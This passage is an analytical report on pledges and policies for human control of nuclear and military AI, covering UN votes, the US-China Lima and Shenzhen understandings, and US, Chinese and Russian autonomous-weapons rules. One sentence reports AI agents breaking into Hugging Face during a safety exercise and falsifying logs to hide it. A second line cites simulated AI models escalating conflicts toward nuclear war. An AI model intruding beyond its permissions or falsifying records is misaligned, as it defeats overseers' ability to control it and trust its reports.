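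The 2003 invasion of Iraq also provides evidence. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. None of this evidence concerns nuclear warning officers, who work in teams, have several sources of data and know what a mistake would mean. Petrov disbelieved his computer, but one case does not show how often other officers would do the same. Software that has been right for years is also harder to doubt than the new and faulty system he was using.

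How much the bias matters depends on what else could stop a false alarm. Saltini and Pan recommend event trees, which engineers use to calculate the chance that every safeguard fails in turn. To use invented numbers, suppose that software produces a convincing false warning once every ten years, backup sensors fail to correct it one time in 100, and an alert officer misses the error one time in 100. A false warning would then reach the head of state about once in 100,000 years. If the officer instead accepted half of these false warnings, it would happen about once in 2,000 years. With no officer, it would happen about once in 1,000 years.

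The state with the deferential officer has kept its pledge, but the officer makes the system only twice as safe as it would be without him. The system is less safe if the same AI also processes the backup data, because one error could then defeat both safeguards. The recommended responses may also be wrong. Saltini cites a simulation in which five AI models tended to escalate conflicts, one of them to the point of nuclear war. Those models are now old, and better ones may give better advice, but they would also be more persuasive when wrong.

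Defenders of the pledge can reply that it at least excludes a launch that no person ordered, and that even a deferential officer halves the risk in the example. The Arms Control Association calls the commitments "meaningful first steps" but acknowledges that they leave other risks unaddressed. Critics inside a government can also cite the allies' wording. If a person must control the actions that inform a decision, an officer with ten seconds and no independent data arguably does not meet the standard.

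Saltini and Pan think that this minimum commitment can itself do harm by giving governments a false sense of security. They would rather states agreed on numerical limits for the risk of accidental launch. Their criticism applies most strongly to promises that cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is less clear that the pledges have made anyone complacent. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear states on putting the principle into practice, but those states might have been just as slow without a pledge.

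### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico drafted a General Assembly resolution asking for human control over AI in nuclear command and control, and introduced it on 30 October 2025 in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. Mexico stressed that the text created no new process and had no budgetary consequences, according to the transcript of the *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (United Nations, 2025). The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

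On 1 December 2025 the full UN General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reported in January 2026 that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits |
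| Russia | Against | Premature; nuclear states should discuss it first; no agreed meaning of AI or human control |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None in their speeches of 30 October and 3 November, which dealt with other resolutions |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons, according to RSIS |
| India | Abstained | The subject needs more study; AI could improve command and control |
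| Pakistan | Abstained | The text overlooked risks outside command and control, and differences in how states run and disclose their systems |

Three of the states voting against had already promised much of what the resolution asked for. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, rejected the text and immediately repeated their commitment on "informing and executing". India's delegate likewise restated the country's position, saying that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons but that the Assembly should not stigmatise a whole technology, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

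Differences in scope account for part of this. According to a United Nations press release on the vote, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The only clear promise China and India had made was much narrower, covering just the decision to use a weapon. Governments could also interpret the Assembly's demand differently. Su and colleagues point out that China uses the term "command, control and communications" mainly for software and applications, while the American definition includes warning, planning and decision-making.

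Scope is a weaker explanation for the allies, whose own formula is nearly as broad. They may have objected more to the Assembly telling them what to do. It also urged nuclear states to publish national policies affirming human control, and RSIS suggests that those voting against wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The American vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general supports this reading. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that Washington supported a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, warning of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The votes suggest that these states want to keep deciding for themselves what their promises mean, so a rival would be wrong to treat the votes as evidence that they plan to automate their launch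 decisions.

Russia's objection about definitions was reasonable, as the range of national wordings shows. But Russia weakened its argument a few months later by issuing its own statement, which referred to a "decisive role" for people that was equally undefined.

Mexico's concessions during the drafting won over few doubters. Japan praised its efforts to accommodate different views but still abstained, because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost so much of its original ambition, and complained that the nuclear states had still not supported it. Switzerland also voted in favour, but thought the text took too little account of what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons.

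The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. At a conference in early December of that year, 75 states belonging to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals entirely under human control, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

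## What the US and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 and 2026

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such pledge that two rivals made together, as the United States and its allies had made the 2022 nuclear pledge without their rivals. Both governments published the Lima pledge in nearly the same words. Two years later, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary announced a promise covering military decisions in general, but the two governments' accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ.

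### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to work on the risks of AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their officials held the first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a White House technology official and a State Department envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them more as a way to stabilise relations, as climate talks had once been.

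The Geneva talks probably did not touch on nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, and separate talks on nuclear arms had resumed briefly and then stalled. In September 2024 China also declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action from the summit in South Korea. The Lima pledge two months later therefore looked like a change of mind. When a reporter asked how it had come about, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that was a question for Beijing and added only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

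China may have accepted the Lima sentence but not the blueprint because of their wording. The blueprint repeated the allies' broad formula, which covers informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. China may also have preferred a promise made directly to Washington to a text negotiated among dozens of states.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) both record "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The presidents "affirmed" this need in the American version and "stressed" it in the Chinese one. The Chinese readout covered the rest of AI more briefly, but about three and a half hours later the ministry posted a spokesperson's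 fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included what the readout had left out.

| Point on AI | US readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Addressing AI risks and improving safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

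Xi had not refused to discuss military AI, though the first Chinese document, read alone, might have suggested that he had. An omission from a Chinese readout is therefore weak evidence that China disagrees.

A third Chinese version, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), added "instead of AI" to the statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This makes the pledge slightly narrower than in the governments' own readouts, where the nuclear sentence does not mention AI, although the sentences around it do. Read by itself, that sentence would also exclude a launch decision by simple automatic machinery of the kind that Soviet planners considered for Perimeter.

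Sullivan presented the sentence mainly as a foundation for later talks. He did not think that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere", he told reporters, and he described human control over nuclear use as a straightforward proposition on which to build. The sentence did not require either state to stop anything it was doing, so a rival can learn very little from the fact that both have apparently kept it.

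Some commentators were more enthusiastic. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called the pledge a big victory for Biden, and an analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it the notable development in an American readout that largely repeated the previous year's. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) was closer to Sullivan's view. Nover also described the pledge as covering decisions to "deploy" nuclear weapons. That could include sending mobile launchers out of their garrisons, which the Lima sentence does not cover.

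Reporters asked Sullivan whether Trump, who would take office in January, had given any assurance that he would carry the agreement forward. "No, obviously not," he replied. The Geneva channel ended with the change of government, as did the State Department post that had helped to lead it, according to Asia Society. The nuclear pledge that the Trump administration issued in May 2026 covers more than the Lima agreement did, so the United States has not gone back on its promise, but the talks that Sullivan had hoped to build on that agreement had lapsed.

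### The "super intelligence" dialogue

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). More than two years had passed since the Geneva talks, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found remarkable given how quickly AI was developing.

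Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. By then the Trump administration had begun calling AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the administration uses it for AI in general, so an American promise about SI should also apply to the ordinary AI software in a drone.

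The visit produced two parallel texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes one after the other.

| Item | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
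| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The two governments' texts are so similar that officials probably negotiated them phrase by phrase. The obvious difference is that Beijing continued to use "AI" in its text, although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "SI". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but neither confirmed nor denied what Trump had written.

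Neither text mentions weapons or human control. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) does not repeat the Lima sentence among the eight outcomes. It separately reports that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Depending on who answers the calls, that memorandum could matter more in a military emergency than a channel for AI incidents.

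The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House also gave no date for the channel to begin, and did not explain which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested how it might be used. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems. Recently, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that an incident involving nuclear command and control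 should reach both leaders quickly.

Triolo also said that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notification and probably assign technical staff to the job. They would also have to protect sensitive information, because neither wants to reveal how its systems work or where they are weak.

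A working communication channel could help with pledges of human control, though it would not verify them. If an autonomous drone sank a patrol boat, the drone's owner could call to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. A government that had ordered it could falsely claim the same. But if that government had promised to keep people involved in such decisions, it would be admitting that it broke the promise, which makes the excuse slightly less attractive.

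On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told an audience in New York that Washington had "begun that important work" by establishing the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He still described the incident channel as something the countries had agreed to set up. The Korea Times had read the promised November exchange as a reference to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments could meet their deadline without bringing any technical experts together. It is unclear whether the experts have met since or whether the channel has opened.

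### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Bessent and Trump described the result the next day, and Xinhua published China's version.

| Speaker | Reported words | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, on CNBC | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Central |
| Trump, at the White House | "joint guardrails" | Not specified |
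| Xinhua, on what Xi told Trump | "ensure that AI remains under human control" | Not specified |

Trump's remarks are consistent with Bessent's account but don't confirm it, because guardrails could equally mean rules for testing commercial chatbots. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", which suggests that he was thinking of industry at least as much as the armed forces.

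No published text appears to record the military understanding, so the public evidence for it is Bessent's CNBC interview, which both Frudd and The Straits Times cite. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more detail but had received no reply when it published Frudd's report. Bessent does not run the armed forces, but he was well placed to know what the presidents had discussed. He had travelled to Shenzhen with Trump and, according to InfoCom, had worked with Chinese officials on the incident channel before the September summit.

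Xinhua's wording, as Rediff quotes it, neither confirms nor denies what Bessent said. It describes what Xi thought the two countries should do, not something they had agreed to do, and gives no sign of a military promise. Little of it was new. Xi had already said at the White House in September that the two countries should ensure that AI development "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither Frudd nor The Straits Times reports a Chinese response to Bessent's interview.

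Bessent may still have described a real agreement. The Lima sentence on military AI was also missing from China's first readout, and Beijing has no obvious objection to the principle, since its 2025 white paper called for human control of weapons. But China's silence does not show that it agreed. In September Beijing did not dispute Trump's claim about the term SI, then ignored it in its own documents. It could treat Bessent's claim the same way. If the United States later accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, China could deny ever making such a promise without contradicting Xinhua's account.

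China would also have difficulty holding the United States to the understanding. Its officials would have to quote a television interview with a cabinet member whom Trump could dismiss or correct at any time.

### What "major" and "involved" could mean

Bessent described the promise in different ways during the interview. He first said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover even a single shot, while the last covers only the launch of major operations.

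The differences do not matter in an extreme case. Suppose Chinese software predicts that American bombers on Guam are about to attack and fires missiles at their base without any officer's approval. This would break the promise however Bessent phrased it, because software would have started a major operation by itself.

A less obvious case might arise during a blockade of Taiwan. An American commander sends 200 drones to patrol the strait for twelve hours, with instructions to attack any warship that aims its weapons radar at US aircraft. In the ninth hour the drones detect such a signal and sink a Chinese destroyer. The commander has kept the promise about launching, because a person launched the operation, but he may have broken the promise about "any military decisions", because software decided that this ship met the conditions.

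Whether the action was "major" is also hard to settle. A patrol is routine, but sinking a destroyer could start a war, and nobody knew when the drones took off which it would be. A threshold based on the operation's size would exempt the patrol. If the threshold depended on the consequences, the commander could not know he had crossed it until the ship had sunk.

"Involved" is even looser. It could mean that a person must approve each attack (a human in the loop), or only that someone must watch the drones and be able to recall them (a human on the loop). On the weakest reading, the commander was involved because he wrote the instructions nine hours earlier. TechRadar observed that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

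The Pentagon's directive could allow the patrol if its reviewers found that the commander had exercised an appropriate level of judgement. The United States could therefore honour a promise about launching major operations without changing its rules. A strict promise about every military decision would forbid some weapons that the directive permits. It would be strange for Washington to accept such a limit through a Treasury secretary's interview while planning a new command for autonomous warfare, so a Chinese planner would be wise to assume that the promise covers only the launch of major operations.

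The lenient reading of the Shenzhen understanding is also probably more credible, because it requires less of the two countries. Leaders want to decide for themselves whether to start a war, just as they do with a nuclear launch.

Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that the United States "must stay ahead" and called Chinese models dangerous. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The pledge is harder to separate from the competition than Bessent suggested. Rivals can compete over a technology and still agree not to use it in a particular way, but a state that has a person approve each step acts more slowly, and speed is part of what the two countries are competing for.

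### The statement with Putin

After their own meeting, Trump and Xi met with Vladimir Putin for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Unlike the Trump-Xi talks, the summit ended with a written declaration. According to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026), the American, Chinese and Russian versions are nearly the same apart from the order of the leaders and countries.

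The text, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces in full, has four points. Three concern reform of the UN, supplies of refined petroleum and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the declaration does not mention AI or human control.

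They could have included human control fairly easily. All three governments had already issued statements about the role of people in nuclear decisions, and two of them had agreed on the Lima sentence. Russia's dislike of the term "human control" may have prevented it, or perhaps nobody proposed it. The subject could still come up in the promised dialogue, since a launch caused by faulty software is a nuclear risk.

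The declaration sets no date, format or level for that dialogue. Putin acknowledged it contained no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused three-way talks on cutting arsenals. It has more than 600 warheads, while Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. An objection based on this difference would not apply to talks about human control, because a state can keep people in charge of its warheads without giving up any of them.

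Ronald Reagan used the phrase about nuclear war in his 1984 State of the Union address, and the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it jointly in Geneva in November 1985. Two years later they signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with inspections on each other's territory. The phrase did not produce the treaty, which negotiators had been discussing for years. But its adoption in 1985 accompanied serious bargaining over weapons, unlike its use in November 2026.

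### First steps without second ones

Most of those who welcome these agreements claim only modest benefits for them. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit might already have achieved close to as much as relations between the two countries allow. He thought talks could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Chinese expert who calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrower work, including joint or parallel exercises and talks about terminology. She warns that one side could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack.

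Talks about terminology might do more for human control than another declaration. American and Chinese officers could each explain, without revealing any secret software, whether a person was sufficiently involved in a case like the drone patrol. If their answers differed, both governments would at least learn before a crisis that they had promised different things.

Trump's position had also shifted. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. By November he was talking about joint guardrails, though he had not said what they were. Diplomacy may have contributed to the shift.

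Critics doubt that such statements produce results. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said that arms control needed more than "diplomatic theater and photo opportunities" at the Shenzhen summit. Afterwards he called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but asked for "much more than rhetoric". He was talking about the meeting with Putin and nuclear disarmament, but his complaint applies even more strongly to the military understanding between Trump and Xi, which produced no agreed text.

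The record since 2024 mostly supports the critics. Sullivan presented Lima as a beginning, but the talks that should have followed it stopped within months. The 2026 dialogue could end the same way if it depends on a few officials who leave with the next administration. The Lima meeting did produce a sentence that both governments published and that either can quote to the other. Trump and Xi could publish a shared sentence on Shenzhen when they next meet, which Reuters expected to be at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

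## National policies on autonomous weapons in the United States, China and Russia

The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, concerns major military operations. Each country's own policy determines what a single drone or missile may do without a person's approval. The United States, China and Russia all promise some form of human control over their weapons, but none promises that a person will approve every attack.

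### What the American directive requires

The central rule of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is that every weapon it covers must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The US government explained in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that "appropriate" is a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

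The other requirements in the 2023 Department of Defense text are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt its operators for further instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions off. The department must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review it.

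A weapon that chooses its own targets usually also needs the approval of three senior officials before full development, and again before it enters service. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, an exemption that would cover a gun like the Phalanx. It applies only to weapons aimed at objects, so a sentry gun that picked out people would still need senior approval.

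The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", but the rule about human judgement still applies. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. An earlier act requires annual reports to Congress until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress may therefore know fairly well how the department applies its rules, though rivals do not.

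Outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The directive does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service stresses. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule, and it sets out how to approve weapons that operate without a human in the loop. Foreign planners should give more weight to the directive than to the official's statement, because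 officers and weapons designers have to follow the directive.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out software that only helps staff choose targets. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped the US military orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Early in the war, US forces also hit a school beside a naval base in the city of Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, and NOTUS attributes it to reportedly outdated data. Neither report shows that AI chose the school, but a person who approves strikes at such a pace depends heavily on the data on the screen. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system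 itself.

### Whether the directive still stands

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for modest changes to the existing definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September. Press reports that autumn on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare mention no new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The department must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so the committees would probably learn of a new version before a rival did.

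The military had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in the report that NDTV carried. Previously, a person started each action. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that fast wars and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and does not authorise the use of such systems. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

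Members of Congress have tried to write the directive's rule into law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, both Democrats, introduced one of several bills on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee took most of the AI provisions in its draft of the annual defence bill from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but also used substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and, unlike the directive, would ban AI from the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

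The draft also describes what a weapon needs for people to exercise judgement over it. Operators must be able to supervise it and to intervene or end an attack. The weapon must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it must record the data and logic it used to select targets. But the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to certify that such weapons work, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a new directive but would welcome a law making people central to decisions about force.

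The United States has also promoted similar principles abroad through its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued in final form in November 2023. It is a non-binding list of good practices such as legal review, testing, training and the ability to switch a system off. The list includes "appropriate care" in using military AI but no requirement that a person approve an attack. By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. The Congressional Research Service still gave that figure in March 2026, so the effort to recruit more states may have stalled. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration.

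### The weapon China offered to ban

China had made a more ambitious proposal in April 2018, when its delegation to UN talks in Geneva called for a treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The delegation stressed that the ban would apply only to use, so states could still develop and build such weapons.

The proposal was also narrower than it sounded because of how China defined the weapon. According to a position paper that it submitted that month, a lethal autonomous weapon has at least five characteristics:

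- it carries enough force to kill
- no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets
- it learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what people expected

This definition would exclude a drone with an off switch or one that attacks only tanks. Commanders would have little use for a weapon that meets it, because it might attack their own troops. The laws of war also already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. A rival therefore has good reason to believe that China would keep this promise, but gains almost nothing from it.

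China came closer to a usable standard in 2022, when it suggested dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It would ban the unacceptable weapons, defined as those with the five characteristics. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they remained under human control, which meant among other things that people could suspend them at any time. That requirement would rule out some weapons that armies want, including drones designed to keep hunting after they lose contact with their operator. But many weapons fit neither group, and China did not explain how to treat them. Its November 2025 white paper calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" but does not define "relevant".

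China has not always backed other governments' proposals. In December 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked the secretary-general for a report. China abstained, while the United States voted in favour and Russia voted against.

### Russia accepts control but not a common standard

In its December 2024 comments to the UN, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons with AI but opposed the term "meaningful human control". It also rejected the terms "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which resembles the American wording, and "reliability" and "traceability", which correspond to two of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia held the person who makes the decision responsible for the use of force.

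Russia points out that international law does not define these terms. Negotiators could define them in a treaty, but Russia has opposed that too, arguing that existing law is sufficient. In earlier papers for the Geneva talks, it listed several ways to exercise control, including limits on a weapon's targets, operating time and area, and the ability to intervene and shut the weapon down. It wanted each state to choose among these methods.

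Many of these measures also appear in the American directive, so the two countries' policies are more alike than their disagreements over terms suggest. The main difference is that the Pentagon has published a procedure its officials must follow, so Congress can ask whether they followed it. Foreign governments and Russian critics have much less to ask about in Russia's comment.

### One swarm, several tests

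To see how the policies differ in practice, suppose an American commander learns that enemy tanks are moving through a valley that civilians have left. She sends 40 drones into an area ten kilometres square for 90 minutes, with instructions to attack one model of tank. Software divides the valley among the drones and assigns them tanks to attack. Any drone that leaves the area or runs out of time shuts itself down. Ten minutes after launch, the enemy jams the radio link, so nobody can see what the drones are doing or call them back. The drones then destroy 12 tanks.

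Under the American directive, these drones are autonomous weapons because the commander chose a type of tank, which the directive does not count as a "specific target group". They need senior approval because they are attacking, not defending a base or ship. They could plausibly get it, since the commander judged where, when and against what to use force, the software kept to her limits, and the shutdown rule dealt with the loss of contact. The reviewers would also have to be satisfied with the testing, the legal review and the risk to anyone still in the valley.

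The swarm fails a strict requirement for a human in the loop, because nobody selected or authorised the attack on any particular tank.

| Test | Result for the swarm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Could pass | The commander set the target type, area and time |
| China's 2018 definition | Outside the ban | It stops by itself and attacks only one kind of target |
| China's 2022 "acceptable" group | Fails once jammed | Nobody can suspend it |
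| Russia's list of controls | Could pass | Limits on targets, time and area count as control |
| Strict human in the loop | Fails | Nobody authorised each attack |

If the commander had instead seen the same 12 tanks in a column on a satellite image and sent the drones to destroy that column, she would have selected a specific group. Drones that could operate only this way would count as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, and would not need the senior review. The software would still decide which drone struck which tank, and when, and an outside observer of the attack could not tell the two missions apart.

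### What the three countries are building

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread drones and robots throughout the US armed forces. It would be the first new American combatant command since Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The name is slightly misleading, since many drones have a remote pilot. The directive does not prevent the Pentagon from creating the command or buying weapons for it.

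The command does not exist yet. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* states that the president could create it under existing law, although some of the buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. By early December, support for the command in the annual defence bill looked uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

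A rival can learn more from the Pentagon's budget request than from the announcement. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, nearly 240 times the roughly $226 million the group had previously received, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The money could just as easily buy drones that wait for a person's approval as drones that don't, but a rival would reasonably treat the request as a costly signal that the United States intends to rely on autonomy.

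Investment in oversight has been much smaller. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the division that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

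China has also built autonomous weapons while calling for limits on them. The analyst Elsa Kania noted that on the day China made its 2018 proposal in Geneva, its air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. China displayed a range of uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines at its military parade in September 2025. In January 2026 state television showed a test in which one soldier handled more than 200 drones. At five seconds per drone, he would need almost 17 minutes to check them all once, so in a fast battle he could be on the loop at best.

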